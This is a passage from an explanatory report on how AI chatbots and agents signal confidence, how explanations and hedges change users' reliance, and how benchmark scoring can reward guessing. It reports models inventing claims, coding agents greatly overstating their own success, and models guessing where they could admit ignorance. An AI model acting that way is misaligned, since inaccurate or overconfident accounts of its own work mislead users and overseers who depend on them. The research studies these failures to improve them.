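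Two models that state similar confidence can also deserve very different amounts of trust. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time.

A long answer needs more than one confidence score. A page of advice on verapamil may contain twenty claims, and "85% confident" doesn't show which to doubt. Sánchez documents a case in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about the material, and an overall score would not separate the two. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to train models to break a response into claims that a reader could check one at a time, each with its own confidence. To train or test such a system, someone has to check whether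 each claim is true, which is far more work than marking one multiple-choice answer.

### Agents that act over many steps

Agents' estimates of their own success are worse than most of these. Kaddour and colleagues gave coding agents 100 programming tasks, then had the same model review each proposed fix. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of the chance of success was 73%, but only 35% of its fixes worked. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, with 22% of fixes working, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 27% working. GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on all five benchmarks in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.24 to 0.66.

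Seeing more of the work didn't reliably help the reviewers. Claude's confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of its tasks, but somewhat more on the successes than on the failures. Reviewers tended to separate good attempts from bad ones slightly better before any code existed than after reading the finished fix, though the differences were too small to be sure of. This is perhaps because a plausible-looking fix is reassuring. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

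Even if an agent's confidence is reliable at every step, users can't tell from it alone how likely the whole task is to be right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 95% confidence in each, and is right at each 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of runs. If its errors all fall in the same runs, the figure is 95%. The agent is perfectly calibrated at each step in both cases, so Lin and colleagues argue for measuring calibration over whole tasks, at several points in each. In their experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in long tasks.

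Training can improve matters. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a model with 7 billion parameters state its confidence *c* at every step, and rewarded it according to whether the whole task succeeded (*Y* = 1) or failed (*Y* = 0). The reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)². If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1 - (c - Y)^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

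which is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. In a text-based household game, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without hurting the agent's success rate.

The trained agent mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it, and still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Some of the apparent skill in Hathidara's experiments on recorded games was also illusory, because in two of the three games, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success about as well as the trained confidence, or better.

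### Putting a probability into words

Even a good probability has to be communicated to the patient, and chatbots mostly do this in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), by Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, tests whether models choose fitting words. The researchers gave nine models sets of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as the output of another system that predicts floods, cancer or drug reactions. For each set, the model had to pick one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers varied the average of the estimates and how tightly they clustered.

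Their calibration score runs from 0 to 1. It rises when a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers and falls when the model leaves some phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same phrases for the same input. Its choices were also close to the meanings that experts and the UN climate panel assign to such phrases, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other models, most of them small, were much less accurate. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

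On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Nearly all the models defaulted to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the numbers. The researchers then stated the typical risk and the degree of certainty in the prompt, but scores did not improve. They conclude that the models have trouble choosing words, not doing the statistics.

The low uncertainty scores partly result from the study's design. Even the most scattered sets of estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so arguably none should have been called "completely uncertain", but a model that never used the phrase lost points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the estimates instead of their original parameter, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Still, if a chatbot says "somewhat certain" about both a solid estimate and a shaky one,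 a patient can't tell from the phrase which is which.

### Outcomes as a check

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing what the model computed, and nobody has a full, readable record of that. Confidence estimates largely avoid this problem. "90% sure" is a good estimate if about nine in ten such answers are right, whatever happened inside the model. The model tends to give an answer higher confidence when it is presented as the model's own, which suggests that the figure is a poor report of any inner state of knowledge, but the patient can still use it if it matches the share of right answers.

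She does need someone to have counted the outcomes. This is easiest for tasks where it matters least, such as exam questions, which have an answer key, and programming tasks, which have tests. For the mathematical conjectures, the researchers had to write about 13,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof, and some of those proofs still assume geometric facts without proving them. Also, no outcome can confirm or refute a single estimate. If an answer given at 90% confidence is wrong, it may be the one in ten that was expected to be wrong.

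A hospital could have pharmacists check a sample of the chatbot's answers about drug pairs. As calculated earlier, the patient should call a pharmacist whenever the risk of error is above about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's "no interaction" answers are wrong, the pharmacists would have to check about 300 of them, all given to questions like hers, and find no mistakes.

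## How explanations and uncertainty signals change users' decisions

Suppose pharmacists find that 95% of a chatbot's answers about drug pairs are right, and the chatbot starts showing that figure. A patient might call a pharmacist only about the answers that need checking, call about all of them, or ignore the figure. Researchers can find out how the figure affects patients' decisions only by running experiments with people, and the same is true of explanations.

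### Counting good and bad decisions

The most informative experiments record two answers to each question. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. Researchers can then count two kinds of error:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, then switched to the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{right at first, AI wrong}}$$

$$\text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then rejected the AI's right answer}}{\text{wrong at first, AI right}}$$

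If 100 people correctly say that two drugs interact and 30 of them change their minds when the AI says otherwise, overreliance is 30%. If another 100 wrongly say that the drugs don't interact and 40 of them stick to their answer after the AI corrects them, underreliance is 40%. Reliance is appropriate when both figures are low.

Many experiments don't record people's answers before showing them the AI's, and count only how often the final answers match the AI's. This overstates the AI's influence, because people often reach the same answer by themselves. In an experiment for *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), people who never saw the AI's answers to eight medical questions gave matching answers 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw them.

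Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than observing what they do, but their reports can differ a lot from their behavior. In the same experiment, participants said they had used their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, but the software recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some people may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. Even accurate reports of trust have limited value, because a feature that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers doesn't help users tell them apart.

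A stricter standard is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. For yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *r* the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" ends up with the right "no", so the pair's accuracy is

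$$A = a\,r + (1-a)(1-o)$$

If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a user who rejects 5% of its right answers loses 45 of them. She then has to correct more than 45 of its 100 wrong answers for the two together to do better than the AI alone, which is hard if she asked because she didn't know the answers.

### What explanations do to right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people alone and the people working with it. Users then do best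 by accepting every recommendation, so anything that persuades them to accept more will improve their accuracy.

Chatbots explain their answers in fluent paragraphs, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on whether these explanations work any better. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw one prepared answer from "Theta", an invented system. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written to justify the answer, and half came with links to three sources, in every combination. The researchers asked participants not to search the web but let them open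 the links.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on Theta's right answers and their accuracy on its wrong ones. With nothing else to go on, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose true answers seem implausible.

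Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose by about three points. Part of this gain may come from people who distrust any answer without an explanation, since 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave none. Participants apparently couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. When they rated how well the response justified its answer on a seven-point scale, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51.

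Sources did better, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. More careful people may click more, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, whereas invented references from a chatbot could make wrong answers more convincing.

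Reasoning models also give users a chain of thought or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested both on high-school graduates, who could follow the science in a problem but probably not solve it. Each participant judged whether eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 participants.

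| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, left acceptance of wrong answers about the same, and matched two-sided arguments (for and against an answer) on accuracy. Summaries also did better than no explanation on both counts. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing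 them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Two-sided arguments are still worth testing in a larger study, because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 percentage points, more than anything else tested. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. The main results have no significance tests.

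Participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning in 56.5% of cases. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful. A company that chose explanations by user ratings would pick the kind least connected to the model's computation.

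### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often disappoint because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, describing the AI's reasoning doesn't make this possible by itself. They also think that for most tasks, no explanation would make verification easy, which limits what better explanation methods could achieve.

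A cost calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

A good explanation lowers *c* or raises *d*, for example by quoting the sentence in a drug database that settles the question. A persuasive explanation lowers the user's estimate of *p*, so she stops checking even though the real risk is the same. The same explanation can save a pharmacist time but only reassure a patient.

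*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* contains a natural test. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil at about half, well short of the two thirds its answer required. Three wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, and participants accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions weren't assigned at random, so the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size is discouraging, because most people still accepted the wrong answers even though a check like the Brazil one takes only a few seconds of arithmetic.

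Fok and Weld also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was right on that occasion, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting its answer was a sensible policy at the time. If the chatbot's "no interaction" answers are wrong once in 1,000 times, it is sensible for the patient to accept them, because the risk is below her threshold of about 1%. When an answer is wrong, an experimenter who grades by outcome would still record her acceptance as overreliance.

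### Confidence scores and hedged answers

Before chatbots were common, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence scores with explanations. According to Palod and colleagues, the scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

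Confidence scores can help users judge when to trust an AI without improving their decisions, if the users have nothing better to fall back on. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and both figures are accurate. A user who would be right half the time on her own should accept all 200, so the scores change nothing. If she would be right on 75 of the less certain questions, she gains 15 right answers by using her own judgement there. To improve decisions, a confidence score therefore has to be combined with another source of answers, such as the user's own knowledge, a search engine or a pharmacist.

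For the *I'm Not Sure, But…* experiment, researchers recruited people in September 2023 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They kept 404 participants after excluding 38% of the responses for poor quality. Participants could search the internet. One group answered eight yes-or-no medical questions without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of those groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers. One group saw it in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

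| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so these changes together mean that the answers people stopped accepting were mostly wrong. The changes with general hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, and took 1.57 minutes per question instead of 2.13. Nearly everyone in that group searched the web, which was a better source for these questions than the AI.

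The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges couldn't have helped people by showing them which answers to doubt. With first-person hedges, participants were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). Most likely, frequent hedging made them more careful with every answer. It also reduced their willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which a company may not accept.

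How much people rely on an answer also depends heavily on the exact phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the figures the paper lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Even so, a developer who treats "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as synonyms could change users' behaviour by accident.

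### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on answers that are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people who read a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. The paper compares people's confidence in the answers with the model's own confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the extra error in people's confidence, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

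They then matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, using less certain wording for less certain answers. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested. For the discrimination gap, the evidence was very strong for two models and moderate for the third, where the data were about 6.5 times as likely if the gap had narrowed as if it hadn't. People's confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the model's. The experiments show that suitable wording can make people's beliefs about an answer more accurate, but they measured beliefs rather than decisions. A person who correctly believes that an answer is 60% likely to be right may still act on it without checking.

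Developers can also show uncertainty for parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight hard medical questions to 192 Americans who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one uncertainty value for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a value for each. The fourth saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had given it. Participants could open links and use a search panel.

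| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No signal improved accuracy, and the small differences in that column could be due to chance. Word-level shading significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, so a feature meant to encourage caution had the opposite effect. This may be because a fluent answer contains many words the model found easy to predict, so most of the text looks safe even when the claim is false.

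The step-by-step diagram left agreement unchanged, but it reduced the share of questions for which people opened a link from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share for which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. But it didn't help them reject more wrong answers, as a good substitute for outside help should have. Participants seem to have relied on the model's assessment of its own answers instead of independent evidence.

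These results may not apply to better uncertainty signals. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty figures, and models like GPT-4o-mini are often confident when they are wrong. The three signals also came from different methods and appeared as a bar, a diagram and coloured text, so the groups differed in more than the level of detail.

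### What people think confidence means

An accurate confidence figure can still mislead a user who misunderstands it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users described what an AI's confidence meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

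The team, which included researchers at Meta, then showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a single exchange about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation, or the dose of the blood-pressure medicine labetalol. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and appeared alone or with one of five indicators, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or a row of source icons.

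Confidence indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Correctness made about as little difference. Across all topics, people rated wrong answers only about 0.15 points below right ones, though one wrong answer gave a starting dose of labetalol five times the correct one. People were more sceptical of medical answers in general.

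When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between indicators disappeared, as you'd expect once people no longer needed a clue. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Patients rarely get this kind of feedback. Someone who feels dizzy after taking two interacting drugs may never connect the dizziness with the chatbot. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the dose.

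### Which mistakes each kind of information prevents

On this evidence, explanations are best at stopping people from rejecting right answers. In the two experiments with language models, one-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4 or 5. First-person hedges mostly stopped people from accepting wrong answers, but also made them somewhat less willing to use the system. Word-level shading also signals uncertainty, but it acted much like an explanation and increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

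The better choice depends on how often the AI is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and explanations change acceptance as much as they did for Theta. Users would accept about 105 more right answers and about 2.3 more wrong ones. That is a clear gain if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If it is 100 times as bad, as was assumed for the verapamil patient, the extra harm is about 230 units and the benefit only 105. At that ratio, the explanations would do more good than harm only if the chatbot were right at least about 98% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a more accurate system as they did to Theta, which nobody has tested.

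Sources and two-sided arguments are the most promising options, because each led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Both give users something to check the AI's claim against. The evidence for sources is much stronger because it comes from a larger experiment with a significant result.

The experiments test explanations more fairly than uncertainty signals. Participants saw the kind of fluent justification that chatbots produce, but the hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* and the confidence indicators in Warren and colleagues' screenshots were unrelated to whether the answer was right. These studies show how people react to a signal, but not how well they would decide with an accurate one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tied the wording to the model's confidence and found that participants' beliefs became more accurate. A fairer test of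 the proposal to give users uncertainty information would combine a well-calibrated signal, real decisions and the option to check.

### From online experiments to everyday use

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong half the time. This gives researchers enough wrong answers to study, but current chatbots are far more accurate on ordinary questions. A user who sees one error in 50 answers has less reason to stay alert. Participants also saw fixed answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Even the type of study can change behaviour. When 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, they checked sources 63.8% of the time when they had them. Participants in the online experiment checked them 25.8% of the time.

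Follow-up questions may not help much. In the video study, participants returned to the same tasks and could challenge ChatGPT, ask for its confidence or request sources. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. The few who overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT had usually checked a source.

People say they check chatbots' answers fairly often. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly searched online or read the AI's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, although 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice.

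Seeing errors doesn't make everyone more cautious either. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 49% said that invented or false answers had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some said they trusted a chatbot with everyday questions but not with important ones, which is sensible if they do this in practice.

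Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-report. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and users' next messages from two public collections. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as either asking for support ("Are you sure?") or disputing the answer. The remaining users continued without visible doubt.

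After a hedged answer, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, relative to carrying on, after adjusting for topic, model and answer length. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiments, but it is small. The wording may not be the cause, since models probably hedge more on difficult questions, where users might challenge the answer anyway. The pattern also varied with the task. In requests for technical help, users who read a hedged answer were more likely to ask for support but less likely to dispute it.

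The same records suggest that users seldom get the feature that worked best in the experiments. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The actual gap is probably smaller, because the software sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority and the records don't include every source that users saw on screen. Still, an answer that mentions "studies" without a link may sound well supported even though it gives the user no source to check.

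Biswas and Lin didn't know which answers were right, so they couldn't measure how well people decided. Their data also lack clicks and searches outside the chat. If the patient phones a pharmacist about verapamil and then returns with another question, they count her as having accepted the chatbot's answer. If she never writes again, the data don't include that exchange.

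## Declining to answer and stating a system's limits

A chatbot that is unsure whether verapamil and Paxlovid interact can tell the patient that it doesn't know and refer her to a pharmacist, instead of giving her a probability. Researchers call this abstention. The patient doesn't have to interpret a probability, but someone else has chosen how uncertain the chatbot must be before it declines to answer.

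### Fewer answers, fewer errors

The simplest way for a system to decide when to abstain is to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and answer only if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong answers, but it also removes right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about drug pairs, and its perfectly calibrated confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on 10.

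| Answers only above | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% |
| 50% | 90 | 74 | 16 | 18% |
| 75% | 70 | 62 | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% prevents six wrong answers but also 24 right ones. That is worth doing only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

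All this depends on how well the confidence estimates distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The coding agents described earlier gave nearly the same confidence to fixes that worked and fixes that didn't. With estimates like these, raising the threshold would mostly reduce the number of answers and barely change the error rate.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule that makes a threshold *t* the best policy. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The instructions tell the model all of this before it answers. If its chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

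$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. In the example of 100 questions, the chatbot would score 8 points by answering everything, 26 with a threshold of 50%, 38 with 75% and 32 with 90%.

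The patient's decision follows the same rule. With the 100-to-1 ratio of harms assumed for her earlier, the penalty is 100 and the threshold is about 99%. Someone asking for help with a pub quiz would want a much lower threshold. A developer who sets one threshold for all users will therefore get it wrong for many of them.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Ordinary benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, which is the same as setting *t* to zero. They therefore reward guessing, which is a likely cause of the poor calibration described earlier. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

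Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Adding tests for hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements, will do little to fix this as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

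*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, tests the argument on 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each of four models answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results with and without the safeguard, with the wrong and unanswered shares calculated from the published scores.

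| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors of every model except Claude, which already abstained far more often. All four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but their scores improved with a penalty of one point per error. The remaining errors probably include many that a model repeats each time, which comparing its answers can't catch.

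The researchers also told the models how the test would score them. Without the safeguard, knowing about a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. A patient who types "answer only if you are 90% sure" might therefore see fewer wrong answers, but she shouldn't expect 90% of the answers she gets to be right.

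These experiments show that the scoring rule can change which of two systems looks better, but nobody trained a model under the new rule, so we don't know from them whether it would make future models hallucinate less. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which can penalise errors in its own training whatever the leaderboards do. The paper explains that a company might hesitate to do this because its headline accuracy would probably fall.

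### What current models do

At least one prominent benchmark penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions about business, health, law, software and other fields, and adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. In the November 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer correctly, about 59%, but had the best net score, 54, because it answered only about 5% wrongly.

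Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Claude scores higher, 68 to 59. With a penalty of three points per error, Gemini would score higher, about 45 to 2. With the patient's penalty of 100, both would score far below a system that never answered. But the models weren't told about these larger penalties and might have abstained more if they had been.

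The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did *not* get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{unanswered}}$$

For Claude Fable 5.1 this rate is about 69%, although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. A model with a low rate may also have left many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered much more than about half of the questions correctly and must have left roughly as many without a full answer.

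Models have improved quickly on this measure. The original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At its launch in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of questions right, but its net score of 20 implies that it got about 37% wrong. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached a net score of 44. Artificial Analysis also counts the benchmark towards its main ranking of AI models, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. That may have encouraged developers to reduce guessing, but newer models also have more factual knowledge.

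Neither version shows how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the questions are hard and version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* study hardly ever declined to answer ordinary health questions.

### Knowledge limits

A system can decline to answer individual questions, and its developers can also tell people in advance what it is not fit for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made this part of its definition of explainable AI. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that a system give reasons for its outputs, that people can understand those reasons, and that the reasons reflect how the system works. Their fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident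 enough in its output.

One example is a program that identifies birds. Given a photograph of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird. If the photograph shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that it found a bird but can't identify the species. In both cases, the user gets a reason instead of a bad answer, so she knows whether a sharper picture would help.

A chatbot can treat a drug question it is unsure about the way the bird program treats a blurry bird. The apple example is harder to apply to a chatbot. The bird program has one job, and an apple is clearly outside it. A general-purpose chatbot takes questions about apples, birds, blood pressure and tax, and its developer didn't design it for any one of them, so there is no obvious point at which it should reply that a question is out of scope.

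### From the system card to the chat window

Developers record limits mainly in documents. A model card briefly describes a model, typically covering its intended uses, how the developer tested it and where it performs poorly. System cards, which AI companies publish with major releases, are longer and also cover the product's safeguards. Phillips and colleagues count model cards as a form of explanation, but one that readers can't ask questions of. For example, a patient who wants to know about drug interactions learns nothing about them from a card that doesn't mention them.

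Many model cards don't state the model's limits. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 17.4% of model cards had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

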